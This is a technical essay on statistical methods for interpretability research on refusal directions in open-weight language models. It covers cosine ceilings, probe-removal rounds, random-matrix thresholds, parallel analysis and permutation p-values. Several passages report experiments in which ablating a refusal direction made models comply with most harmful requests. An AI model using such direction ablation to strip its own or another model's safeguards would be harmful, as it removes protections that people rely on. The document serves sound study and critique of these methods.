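In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify patients' diabetes risk and varied the stated cost of missed cases and false alarms. They measured the cosine between the direction for a higher cost of missed cases and the direction for a higher cost of false alarms. As a ceiling, they used the cosine between estimates of the same direction from two halves of the patients. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two directions stayed close to this ceiling for the first 30 layers and then fell to about 0.8. Without the ceiling,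 it would be hard to tell where the directions really separated.

A stability check can overstate stability when the two samples overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that for most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs of activations had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference vector from 500 pairs. But the 100 pairs came from the same 500, so the expected cosine would have been about $\sqrt{100/500}$, or 0.45, even if the data had contained no true direction. A cosine of exactly 0.9 with the reference implies a cosine of only about 0.76 between vectors from two non-overlapping sets of 100 pairs.

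### Eleven categories of refusal

This check is well suited to the eleven refusal directions of Joad and colleagues. Each was estimated from 32 prompts per class, and noisy estimates of a single direction would show the typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 if $r$ were 0.1 or a little less.

The prompts came from four datasets. WildGuardMix supplied general safety requests, SorryBench supplied four kinds of unsafe or inappropriate request, and XSTest supplied one category for over-refusal. CoCoNot supplied five categories, including incomplete requests, requests the model is unable to carry out, and "humanizing" requests that treat it as a person. Ten of the eleven directions used harmless prompts from the same WildGuardMix pool. All the cosines come from one model, Gemma-2-9B.

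Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 prompts per class from the same category and compared the resulting directions. The mean cosine, reported in the appendices, was between 0.97 and 0.99 for every category. These values are the ceilings needed to judge whether two directions differ by more than sampling noise.

These draws overlapped. The hate-speech category had only 47 usable prompts, so any two draws of 32 shared at least 17. The overlap matters little because the cosines are so close to 1. Correcting for it lowers the hate-speech ceiling from 0.99 to about 0.98, and no category's ceiling falls much below 0.96.

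A second test used a much larger and more varied pool of 11,872 harmful prompts that the model had refused and 8,048 harmless ones that it had answered. Directions computed from 32 prompts per class had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool. The theory predicts that two such small-sample directions will have a cosine of 0.96 squared, or 0.92, with each other, and a separate split-half analysis found 0.92. These cosines imply that $r$ is about 0.7 for the varied pool, and it must be higher for the narrower categories.

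| Comparison in Gemma-2-9B | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two draws from one category | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Two samples from the large mixed pool | 0.92 |
| Harmful against harmless, large pool and XSTest | 0.70 |
| Different SorryBench categories | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| Different CoCoNot categories | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| Safety requests in WildGuardMix and CoCoNot | 0.66 |
| Over-refusal and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

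Sampling noise explains very little of the separation. Correcting for it raises the lowest cosine within CoCoNot, between humanizing and incomplete requests, only from 0.46 to 0.47. The harmless prompts that the directions share would have raised their cosines by about 0.02 at most. The eleven directions really are different, at least as averages over these prompts.

Much of the difference may still come from the datasets. Joad and colleagues compared refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones in both the large pool and XSTest, and the two resulting directions had a cosine of only 0.70. With noise alone, the cosine should have been about 0.95. So the same kind of refusal can produce directions in two datasets that differ almost as much as the directions for two categories do. CoCoNot's safety direction was slightly closer to its own direction for unanswerable questions (0.72) than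 to the WildGuardMix safety direction (0.66).

The control set may contribute to this. The WildGuardMix direction contrasts harmful and harmless prompts from one dataset, whereas the CoCoNot and SorryBench directions also contain whatever distinguishes those datasets from WildGuardMix. However, CoCoNot's safety direction was closest of all to the SorryBench directions, at 0.81 to 0.89, so the directions do not group simply by dataset. Comparisons within one dataset are the most trustworthy. Within CoCoNot, the directions for different kinds of refusal are clearly separated, while those for the SorryBench categories are much more alike.

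The evidence for an over-refusal direction is weaker. Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, and found a direction almost orthogonal to the one for harmful refusals (cosine about 0.10). Split-half reliability was 0.77, so noise does not explain the low cosine. But the over-refusal direction from the large pool had a cosine of only 0.15 with the one from XSTest, which was estimated using just 23 refused prompts. Because the direction barely carries over to a second dataset, it is weak evidence of how a model represents over-refusal in general.

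Joad and colleagues also tested whether the categories differed only in topic. They used a language model to sort the prompts into 18 topics and found that each category covered many of them. No category was therefore limited to one topic, but the mix of topics could still differ between categories and shift their averages.

They then rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, and used the new prompts to build steering directions. In the clearest case, the number of replies that cited the model's limited abilities rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had smaller effects, raising safety-style refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two had no effect. The kind of refusal probably affects the direction, but the strong evidence comes from only one of the six tests.

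### What the eleven directions do

Steering along any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless test prompts. These rates are similar partly because they are all close to the maximum of 100%, so they are weaker evidence for a common mechanism than they appear. At a lower strength, the seven safety and content-policy directions made Gemma refuse at least 96% of harmless prompts, but the other four made it refuse only 47% to 71%. Rates near the maximum also leave little room for change, so it is not very informative that Gemma's steering results changed by at most 0.04 when the researchers used up to 128 prompts per category.

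Ablation separated the categories more clearly. For each category, Joad and colleagues took 47 prompts that Gemma had refused and removed one direction derived from safety prompts. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety or content-policy category, but 34% to 45% of those in the four others, such as incomplete and humanizing requests. More than half of the non-safety refusals disappeared, so the categories partly share this direction, but the remaining refusals depend on something else.

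In a further experiment, the direction for each category was ablated and tested on refusals from all eleven categories. On Gemma, ablating the direction stopped at most 4% of refusals for ten of the categories and 14% for the eleventh. The main text contrasts this with a direction built from a mixture of all the categories, and reports that ablating it stopped 81% of refusals on Gemma, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen. However, the appendix lists these figures as the best results from other prompt sets, and the Qwen figure comes from WildGuardMix alone. The evenly mixed sets averaged 46% on Gemma, 38% on Llama and 35% on Qwen over five random draws.

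Results varied widely between draws. On Qwen, directions from five draws made in the same way stopped between 17% and 64% of refusals. On Gemma, the WildGuardMix category direction stopped 1.8%, while a direction from another 32 harmful prompts in the same dataset stopped 76%. The researchers had filtered the second set by a different label, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, two samples from one dataset can differ this much, so poor transfer between categories is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. A direction can have a high split-half cosine and still have an unstable effect on behaviour, so researchers should also repeat the ablation with new draws of prompts.

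To explain how distinct directions could have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the average of the top ten features raised both refusals and over-refusals, much as the original directions had, while random features had much weaker effects. This supports the idea that the directions share components.

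The size of this common core is less certain. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories. But the ranking used a single token position, and only a few features are active at any one token. If fewer than 1,000 features distinguished the two groups, the rest of each list would be features tied at zero, and a sorting program could fill every list with the same irrelevant ones. Comparing two random groups of harmless prompts in the same way would show how much overlap arises without any refusal.

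### Why rounds of probe removal do not count dimensions

Another way to look for several directions is to train a probe, remove its direction, train a new probe, and repeat until the probes fail. The number of rounds depends heavily on how many prompts the researcher has and how accurately each probe finds the direction, so it may not equal the number of dimensions.

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 explains the first problem. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions, with no $N$ or fewer of them linearly dependent, and label each point "harmful" or "safe". There are $2^p$ ways to do this. The number for which a flat boundary through the origin separates the two groups perfectly is

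$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If some boundary that produces a given labelling of the existing points also passes through the new point, a tiny shift can put the new point on either side, so the labelling extends to two labellings. Otherwise it extends to only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$. Applying this equation repeatedly gives the formula.

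When $p$ is no larger than $N$, the formula gives $2^p$, so every labelling is separable. A probe trained on 64 prompts with 4,096-entry activations can therefore reach perfect training accuracy even with random labels. At 8,192 prompts, half of all labellings are still separable. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, describes this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. He also shows that a perfect fit may not help with new cases, because with so few prompts, one perfect probe would classify a given new prompt as harmful and another would classify it as safe.

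Removing directions does not solve this problem. If the researcher draws 64 new prompts for every round, probes can reach perfect training accuracy for about 4,000 rounds, until fewer than 64 dimensions are left. If the researcher reuses the same 64 prompts and each probe's weights are a weighted sum of their activations, every round removes one dimension from the space those activations span, so the process must stop within 64 rounds. Neither limit depends on how the model represents harm.

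Testing each probe on new prompts shows whether it has found a real signal, but the rounds still don't count dimensions. An estimated direction misses part of the true one, and removing it leaves that part behind. Suppose the model has exactly one direction, and the researcher removes a new difference in means each round, using $n$ new prompts per class. The squared cosine between the estimate and what remains of the true difference is about $r/(r+2/n)$, so the removal leaves a fraction $(2/n)/(r+2/n)$ of its squared length. If $r_k$ is the value of $r$ after $k$ rounds, this gives

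$$\frac{1}{r_k} \approx \frac{1}{r_0} + \frac{kn}{2}$$

With $r_0$ = 0.1 and 32 prompts per class, $r$ is about 0.011 after five rounds, and a third of the original difference, measured by length, remains. With enough test prompts, a sixth probe could beat chance and look like evidence of a sixth dimension. Probes that tilt away from the difference in means to avoid interference can leave even more of that difference in place.

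Repeated removal is also unnecessary, since removing one well-chosen direction is enough for a two-way label. *LEACE* does this by rescaling the activations so that their variance is equal in all directions, removing the part correlated with the label, and then reversing the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that the removed part is at most one direction in the rescaled space.

*LEACE* compares its method with repeated probe removal on BERT, using 18 part-of-speech labels such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of probe removal took out 360 dimensions, but a new classifier still did better than always guessing the most common label. Counting the removed dimensions would therefore suggest that part of speech takes up more than 360, even though LEACE needed to remove only 17 from the same data.

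Neither number measures how many mechanisms the model has, since the 17 follows from the number of labels. The number of removal rounds is not the number of dimensions either, so the success of the second set of probes that Shah and colleagues trained is not evidence of a second dimension of harm.

### One direction in Qwen, several in Llama?

An informal reproduction of the 2024 refusal study on small chat models concluded that the number of directions differs between models. Ablating one direction made two small Qwen models comply with about 90% and 96% of harmful requests, but two small Llama-3.2 models complied with only 21% and 15%. In the smaller Llama-3.2 model, directions from distant layers had low cosine similarity, and ablating the directions from four layers together raised compliance from 21% to 36%. The author inferred that refusal occupies a low-rank subspace in such models.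 The larger Llama-3.1-8B reached about 80% with one direction, so the difference isn't simply between Qwen and Llama.

Noise is probably not the main reason for the low cosines. The 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the study would give a ceiling of 0.98 if $r$ were 0.1, and 0.83 even if $r$ were 0.01. Matching the prompts in each pair may have reduced both the noise and the true difference, so the ceiling still needs measuring at each layer.

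A low cosine similarity between vectors from different layers does not show that any one layer has several refusal directions. The method gives one vector per layer, and a model can represent the same information along different directions as the layers transform it. The gain from removing four vectors is also ambiguous, because removing four imperfect estimates of one direction removes more of it than removing a single estimate does. A useful control would be to divide the prompts into four groups and estimate the direction separately from each group, all at one layer. If removing those four estimates raised compliance just as much, explaining the gain would not require a multidimensional subspace.

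## What singular values would random data give?

Even in a matrix of random numbers, the largest singular value is always above average. To judge whether a large first component reflects structure, a researcher needs to know how large it would be in a matrix of pure noise with the same shape. Random-matrix theory gives this size precisely for an idealised kind of noise. Activations differ from that ideal in several ways, each of which can make ordinary variation look like structure.

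### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Put $n$ activations into a matrix, one per row, with $d$ entries each. Suppose every entry is an independent random number with mean zero and variance $s^2$, so the true variance is $s^2$ in every direction. The measured variance along the $k$th component is $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2/n$. In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur worked out how these values spread when $n$ and $d$ are both large. With $g = d/n$, the non-zero values fill the interval between two edges,

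$$\lambda_\pm = s^2\,(1 \pm \sqrt{g})^2,$$

with density

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi g s^2 \lambda}.$$

If $d$ is larger than $n$, the remaining fraction, $1 - 1/g$, of the values are exactly zero. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) explains that no nonzero values fall outside the interval in the limit, so the largest converges to the upper edge.

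With 200 prompts and activations with 4,096 entries, $g$ is about 20.5, and the 200 non-zero values lie between 12.4 and 30.5 times $s^2$. The top component of pure noise therefore appears to have about 30 times the variance that any direction really has. This is partly because 200 components account for the variance of 4,096 directions, which brings their average to 20.5 $s^2$. The top component is higher still because it is the direction in which these particular 200 points happen to spread most.

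The top value also varies little from one sample to the next. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) quotes a formula for the typical size of this variation, which gives about 0.17 $s^2$ here. A top value of 32 $s^2$ would therefore be strong evidence against pure noise, even though it is only 5% above the edge.

### When a real component becomes visible

Suppose each activation is noise plus a real component $u\,v$, where $v$ is a fixed vector of squared length $t$ and $u$ is a random number with mean zero and variance 1. The true variance is then $s^2 + t$ along $v$ and $s^2$ in every direction perpendicular to $v$.

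A weak component leaves no trace in the largest singular value. It emerges from the noise only if

$$t > s^2\sqrt{g},$$

which is 4.5 $s^2$ in the example. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved this for complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables, and conjectured the same critical value for real data. Baik and Silverstein proved the limits for real data as well, Gaussian or not, and for any ratio of $d$ to $n$. This matters for language models, where $d$ is usually much larger than $n$.

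Above the threshold, Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, gives both the top value and the angle $\theta$ between the estimated direction and the true one:

$$\lambda_1 \approx (t + s^2)\left(1 + \frac{g s^2}{t}\right), \qquad \cos^2\theta \approx \frac{1 - g s^4/t^2}{1 + g s^2/t}$$

For 200 prompts and 4,096 entries, this gives:

| Strength $t$, in units of $s^2$ | Top value, in units of $s^2$ | Cosine with the true direction |
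|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 30.6 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 42.5 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 71.9 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 121.7 | 0.91 |

A component with $t$ = 10 $s^2$ is easy to detect, because 33.5 exceeds the edge by much more than the fluctuation of 0.17. But the estimated direction is 59 degrees from the true one. A researcher could correctly report one significant component and then steer or ablate along a vector that is mostly noise. A cosine of 0.9 between the estimated and true directions would require $t$ to be about 89 $s^2$.

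These are limits for infinitely large matrices, but they are good approximations at realistic sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 samples of 2,000 variables with two real components. The theory predicted top values of 6.67 and 6, and one simulated Gaussian dataset gave 6.40 and 5.85.

Papers sometimes misstate the threshold because the literature defines a component's strength in two ways. Baik and Silverstein set $s^2$ to 1 and use the total variance along the component, $s^2 + t$, which must exceed $s^2(1+\sqrt{g})$. Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, defines strength as only the added variance, $t$, but gives the threshold for the total. With 200 prompts the slip is minor, raising the threshold from 4.5 to 5.5 $s^2$. With 25 times as many samples as dimensions, it would raise the threshold from 0.2 to 1.2 $s^2$ and wrongly rule out components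 that are easy to detect. Ettori's methods compare measured values with the upper edge, so the slip does not affect them.

The transition applies to searches that do not use labels. Suppose that half of the 200 prompts are harmful and that the real component is the difference $\delta$ between the two class averages. Its strength is $t = \lVert\delta\rVert^2/4$. At $t$ = 10 $s^2$, the difference in means would have a cosine of about 0.57 with the true direction, only slightly better than the top component's 0.51. At $t$ = 4 $s^2$, the top component would be useless, but the difference in means would still have a cosine of 0.40. A difference between harmful and harmless prompts can therefore be real even if no singular value stands out.

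### The participation ratio of noise

The participation ratio has a simple null value as well. In pure noise, each row has a squared length of about $ds^2$, and the dot product of two different rows has an average square of $ds^4$. Adding these up over all rows and pairs gives $\sum\sigma_k^2 \approx nds^2$ and $\sum\sigma_k^4 \approx nd(n+d)s^4$, so

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{(nd)^2}{nd(n+d)} = \frac{nd}{n+d}.$$

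For 55 independent random vectors with 4,096 entries, the ratio is about 54. The 55 probe directions of Shah and colleagues, with their effective rank of 1, are far from this null, but so is almost any set of vectors with something in common. If every pair had a cosine of 0.1, the ratio would fall to about 36. Noise from a shared control set can lower it almost as much. With ten harmful prompts per category and 100 safe prompts, the expected cosine is 0.09, which gives a ratio of about 38. Rejecting this null shows that the vectors are not independent noise, but what they share could be harm, question form or sampling error.

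*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied the same formula to tables of AI test results, with one row per task and one column per model. In all 22 benchmarks, the observed ratio was below the noise value, typically about a fifth of it. Real data almost never look like independent noise, so even a researcher who knows nothing about the subject should expect a rejection.

Unequal variances also lower the ratio, even without a common mean. If the true covariance of the activations has a participation ratio of $D$, the same calculation gives roughly $nD/(n+D)$ for $n$ independent vectors with mean zero. For example, 55 such vectors would have a ratio of about 26 if $D = 50$. Comparing this with 54 would suggest that half of the expected dimensions are missing, even though the vectors have nothing in common except the covariance of the model's activations.

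### The number of prompts limits the rank

A matrix with $n$ rows has at most $n$ non-zero singular values, or $n-1$ after centring. If $n$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions $d$, the effective rank is therefore a small fraction of $d$ even when the data have no low-dimensional structure. With 200 prompts and $d = 4{,}096$, pure noise has an effective rank of about 185 at the 95% threshold, or 4.5% of $d$. With 55 vectors, the fraction cannot exceed about 1.3%.

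Sha and Zhao ran into the same limit with GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Their table had 3,098 models but only three rows of tasks, so the participation ratio could not exceed 3, and they marked the ratio as constrained by the table's shape.

Dividing the measured effective rank by that of a noise matrix of the same shape gives a useful comparison. The 12 to 17 components that Nakamura found in the change from base to chat models should be compared with the number that its prompts could have revealed, not only with the model's 3,500 or more dimensions. Adding prompts directly tests whether the sample size limits the effective rank. It does if the rank keeps rising in proportion to the number of prompts, $n$. If the rank levels off, the limit probably comes from the activations.

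### Why the plain threshold misleads on activations

The Marchenko–Pastur edge assumes that the noise has equal variance in all directions and that the rows are independent. In harmfulness research, the noise is all variation unrelated to harm, including topic, length, grammar and vocabulary. It is large and very uneven across directions.

Suppose that 410 of the 4,096 directions have nine times the variance of the others and that the rows are still independent noise. The average variance is 1.8 $s^2$, and putting it into the plain formula gives an edge of 55 $s^2$. The correct edge for this mixture is about 72.5 $s^2$. Around 25 of the 200 components would lie between the two edges, and a researcher using the plain formula would mistake them for structure, although the prompts have no common component.

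The theory can handle uneven noise. Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*, extend the results to an arbitrary background covariance. For rectangular matrices, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, show that the detection threshold depends only on the singular values of the noise. This is difficult to use in practice because researchers see the noise and the signal only in combination.

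A few extremely large entries cause a different problem. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes "massive activations" as entries that are very large in absolute terms and rare among surrounding entries. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), they can exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude and barely depend on the input's content. They often occur in a fixed coordinate at the first token.

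One such entry can dominate a whole matrix. If 200 rows of noise include a single entry of 1,000 $s$, its square is 1,000,000 $s^2$, while the squares of all the other entries sum to about 819,000 $s^2$. The first component then accounts for 55% of the total and points along one coordinate. Centring hardly helps, because the entry is large in only one row. If every row comes from the same token position and the entry is equally large in all of them, centring removes it. Mixing token positions in one matrix is therefore especially risky.

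These outliers seem to arise in more than one model design. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they would disappear if small language models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, had a separate, protected channel for producing the answer. The outliers reappeared inside the new channel.

The third difficulty is dependence between rows. A researcher may collect 200 activations by taking ten tokens from each of 20 prompts. If the ten tokens from each prompt had identical activations, there would be only 20 distinct samples, and pure noise would give 20 non-zero values between 177 and 234 $s^2$, all far above the plain edge of 30.5 $s^2$. Real tokens from one prompt are similar but not identical, so the plain edge is still too low, though by less. Using one activation per prompt avoids this problem, as long as the prompts are not close variants of each other.

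### Whitening by within-class covariance

One remedy is to rescale the activations so that the noise has equal variance in every direction. The researcher computes the covariance matrix of the activations separately for harmful and harmless prompts, averages the two matrices to get $\Sigma_w$, and multiplies each activation by $\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$. Using variation within each class keeps the difference between the classes out of the noise estimate. If $\Sigma_w$ is accurate, the plain edge applies again with $s^2 = 1$.

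Whitening also changes which components count as strong. It shrinks differences along directions in which prompts already vary a lot and enlarges differences along directions in which they vary little. A component's rescaled strength therefore measures how much it stands out from ordinary variation. For steering, how far the component moves the activations may matter more, and the rescaled strength does not measure that.

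$\Sigma_w$ is hard to estimate. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the estimate has at most 198 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so $\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$ does not exist. Inverting only the non-zero eigenvalues and whitening the same activations with the result makes all of their non-zero singular values equal, which erases real structure along with the noise. The usual compromise is to mix $\Sigma_w$ with a multiple of the identity matrix, but this only partly equalises the noise, and the plain edge is no longer exact. A better estimate needs many thousands of separate prompts, and it is only valid if they vary in the same way as the prompts under study.

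*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) tested whitening in simulations where the noise was correlated within known blocks. With 500 samples of 300 variables, whitening helped several methods find the correct number of components when the correlation was weak or moderate. With 60 samples of 5,000 variables, it made no significant difference, perhaps because the covariance estimates were poor. The data in most studies of harmfulness directions are much closer in shape to the second case than to the first.

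### Parallel analysis

A researcher can generate noise that resembles the data and measure its singular values instead of calculating an edge. John Horn proposed this in 1965 under the name *parallel analysis*. As Dobriban and Owen describe it, Horn simulated independent data with the same variances as the real variables and kept a component if it was larger than the average of its simulated counterparts. Later versions usually require the component to exceed the 95th percentile of those counterparts.

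A version that Buja and Eyuboglu published in 1992 needs no simulated numbers. It shuffles the entries of each column separately, so that every coordinate keeps its own values but loses its connection with the others. This differs from shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless", which leaves each activation intact. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Compute the singular values of the real matrix.
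2. Shuffle every column independently, recompute the singular values, and repeat, for example 19 times.
3. Keep the first component if its singular value exceeds the chosen percentile of the shuffled first values.
4. Continue with the second component, then the third, and stop at the first failure.

The method had no proof for decades, until Dobriban (2017) showed in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* that it selects the components that stand clearly above the noise, provided that the samples are independent, the number of dimensions is large compared with the number of samples, and each component involves more than a few coordinates. Activation studies easily meet the second condition, but massive activations violate the last. Shuffling a column moves a huge entry to another row without making it smaller, so it still raises the threshold that every other component must exceed.

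A strong genuine component can have a similar effect, which Dobriban calls "shadowing". Shuffling turns it into extra noise, so weaker components may no longer exceed the threshold. Dobriban and Owen reduce the problem by subtracting each accepted component before testing the next. They also replace the shuffling with a calculated edge that accounts for the different column variances, which is faster and gives the same answer every time.

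Column shuffling also fails when some rows are noisier than others, because it spreads the extra noise evenly over all rows. In an example from Hong and colleagues, it selected eleven components when there was only one. Their alternative flips the sign of each entry with probability one half. This preserves the size and position of every entry, and therefore the pattern of noise levels, but breaks up any component that depends on consistent signs across many entries. If the noise entries are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, using the maximum over 19 rounds of flips as the cut-off gives at most a 5% chance of finding a component in pure noise.

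In simulated noise with equal variances, 60 samples and 5,000 variables, column shuffling and sign flipping each found a false component in 1 of 100 runs. Three other published methods did so in all 100. The methods can disagree even more on real data. For 5,000 spectra of distant galaxies, measured at 1,081 wavelengths, sign flipping selected 2 or 4 components and column shuffling selected 1 or 133, depending on the comparison rule. Two of the other methods selected 1,080.

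For activations, the assumption most likely to fail is independence between coordinates. In the example with 410 high-variance directions, column shuffling gives the correct edge of 72.5 $s^2$ if each of those directions is a single coordinate. But a model can spread them over many coordinates. In the extreme case, every coordinate has the same variance of 1.8 $s^2$, and both shuffling and sign flipping put the edge back at 55 $s^2$. Both methods would again count about 25 components, which would reflect real correlations between coordinates but have nothing to do with harm.

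Hong and colleagues also propose flipping the signs of whole blocks of dependent entries together, the only method in their simulations that worked under strong correlation. It requires the researcher to know the blocks. If all the coordinates of an activation depend on each other, the block is an entire row. Changing the sign of a whole row leaves every singular value unchanged, so the test could never reject the null hypothesis.

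Parallel analysis can show that a matrix of activations has more structure than it would if its coordinates were independent. To attribute that structure to harm, a researcher still needs to compare the activations with data that has similar ordinary variation, such as the benign topics in the placebo experiment.

### Optimal singular-value thresholds

Other methods instead choose the cut-off that reconstructs a hidden low-rank matrix most accurately. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) assumes independent noise with equal variance. For a large $n$-by-$n$ matrix whose noise has standard deviation $s$, the best cut-off is $(4/\sqrt{3})\sqrt{n}\,s$, or about $2.31\sqrt{n}\,s$, whereas noise alone gives singular values up to about $2\sqrt{n}\,s$. If the noise level is unknown, the cut-off is 2.858 times the median singular value.

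For other shapes, let $\beta$ be the smaller dimension divided by the larger. The factor $4/\sqrt{3}$ then becomes

$$\lambda_*(\beta) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\Big(2(1+\beta) + \sqrt{1+14\beta+\beta^2}\Big)},$$

and $n$ is the larger dimension. With 200 prompts and 4,096 entries, the cut-off corresponds to a measured variance of about 46 $s^2$, well above the edge of 30.5 $s^2$. The component with $t$ = 10 $s^2$ falls between the two. It is real and detectable, but its estimated direction is so inaccurate that including it would make the reconstruction worse. A component has to reach about 24 $s^2$ to pass, at which point its estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.72 with the true one.

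The edge is therefore the relevant threshold for claiming that a component exists. The stricter cut-off is more sensible for using the component's direction in steering or ablation, though it was derived for reconstruction error and guarantees nothing about behaviour.

*ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) extends the approach to correlated noise. Given an upper limit on the number of real components, it estimates the noise distribution from the remaining singular values and uses that estimate to calculate the cut-off. In one simulation with four real components, it kept three, which was the best choice for reconstruction. The method assumes that real components are few and that the singular values of the noise approach a bounded distribution as the matrix grows. If topic and grammar contribute hundreds of components, a low upper limit will treat most of them as noise, and a high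 one will leave few singular values for estimating the noise. Donoho and colleagues note that parallel analysis may be preferable for counting significant factors.

### What spectral studies of activations have found

Ettori stacks the activations of recent tokens into a matrix as a language model writes and compares the matrix's singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Ettori then trains a small network to predict from this comparison whether the model is making things up. On a question-answering dataset, the detector scored 0.894 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and the best alternative scored 0.871, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activations during made-up answers tended to look more like noise.

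The rows of that matrix are consecutive tokens, typically 30 of them, so they are not independent. Ettori's summary of the thesis reports no test of independence or equal variance. The detector can work even if the law misdescribes the noise, because the small network learns whatever pattern separates good answers from bad ones. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that values above the edge are signal.

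Ettori also uses the edge to compress models, keeping only the directions above it and then retraining. This removed about 81% of BERT-base's parameters and slightly improved accuracy. However, the edge depends on an estimate of the noise variance, which Ettori takes from a quantile of the measured values and adjusts to balance model size against accuracy. The number of directions above the edge is therefore partly a tuning choice, and retraining can make up for errors in it.

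*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) drops the assumption of equal variance. It models activations as Gaussian points whose variance differs between directions, and estimates the dimension from the distances between them. In BERT-base and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the estimated dimension fell as text passed through the layers. Hadfield calls the Gaussian assumption a strong one, and the method also assumes that the points are independent.

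Massive activations could also produce a falling dimension. *Measuring Maximum Activations* cites a proof that extremely long vectors in the residual stream compress a model's representations, meaning that a few directions come to dominate. Repeating the measurement without the first token and the largest coordinates would show how much of the decline massive activations cause. The same check would be useful for any harmfulness subspace whose dimension appears to shrink from layer to layer.

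## What should a permutation test shuffle?

Parallel analysis can show that activation coordinates vary together, but not that harm is the reason. To test a claim about harm, a researcher has to shuffle the labels the claim depends on and repeat the analysis. If shuffled labels often give a result as strong as the original result, the real labels probably do not explain the original result.

Three shuffles suit this kind of research, and they support different conclusions:

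| What the researcher shuffles | Null hypothesis | Statistic | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels "harmful" and "harmless" | Both sets of prompts give the same distribution of activations | Length of the difference in means, or probe accuracy on new prompts | The two sets differ in some way |
| Category labels among harmful prompts | Outside the direction they share, all categories have the same distribution | Spread of the category averages at right angles to the shared direction | The categories need more than one direction |
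| Which member of a matched pair counts as harmful | Each difference is equally likely to point either way | Length of the average difference | The pairs have a consistent contrast |

### From shuffles to a p-value

Suppose a researcher shuffles the labels $B$ times and recomputes the statistic each time. If $b$ of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

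The formula counts the real data as one more arrangement. If the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are no different from shuffled ones, so the real statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values, and it lands in the top $k$ with probability $k/(B+1)$. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact if no two arrangements are equivalent. When shuffles can repeat, it slightly overstates the p-value, which does not increase false positives.

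Many programs report $b/B$ instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, show that this rejects true null hypotheses too often. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5%, the real error rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The problem is worse with many tests. If a biologist runs 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing will raise those p-values above zero.

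With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so when $B$ is small, effects of different sizes can get the same p-value. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) compared the effects of fitted directions with those of 100 random directions. Effects of 0.33, 0.60 and 0.76 all had a p-value of 0.010, the minimum possible (1/101).

Correcting for several tests raises the number of shuffles needed. Holm's method, a common correction, multiplies the smallest of $K$ p-values by $K$, the next smallest by $K-1$, and so on. For any result to reach a threshold $\alpha$, the researcher needs

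$$B \ge \frac{K}{\alpha} - 1$$

Three tests at the 1% level need at least 299 shuffles, and testing 32 layers at the 5% level takes at least 639. Comparing every pair among 55 categories of harm means 1,485 tests, which need at least 29,699 shuffles at the 5% level. At these minimums, a single shuffled value that matches the real one can prevent a rejection, so it is wise to run several times as many.

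### Harmful and harmless labels

Shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless" tests only whether the two sets of prompts produce different activations. If they do, the cause may be writing style rather than harmfulness, and the test doesn't determine how many directions the difference involves.

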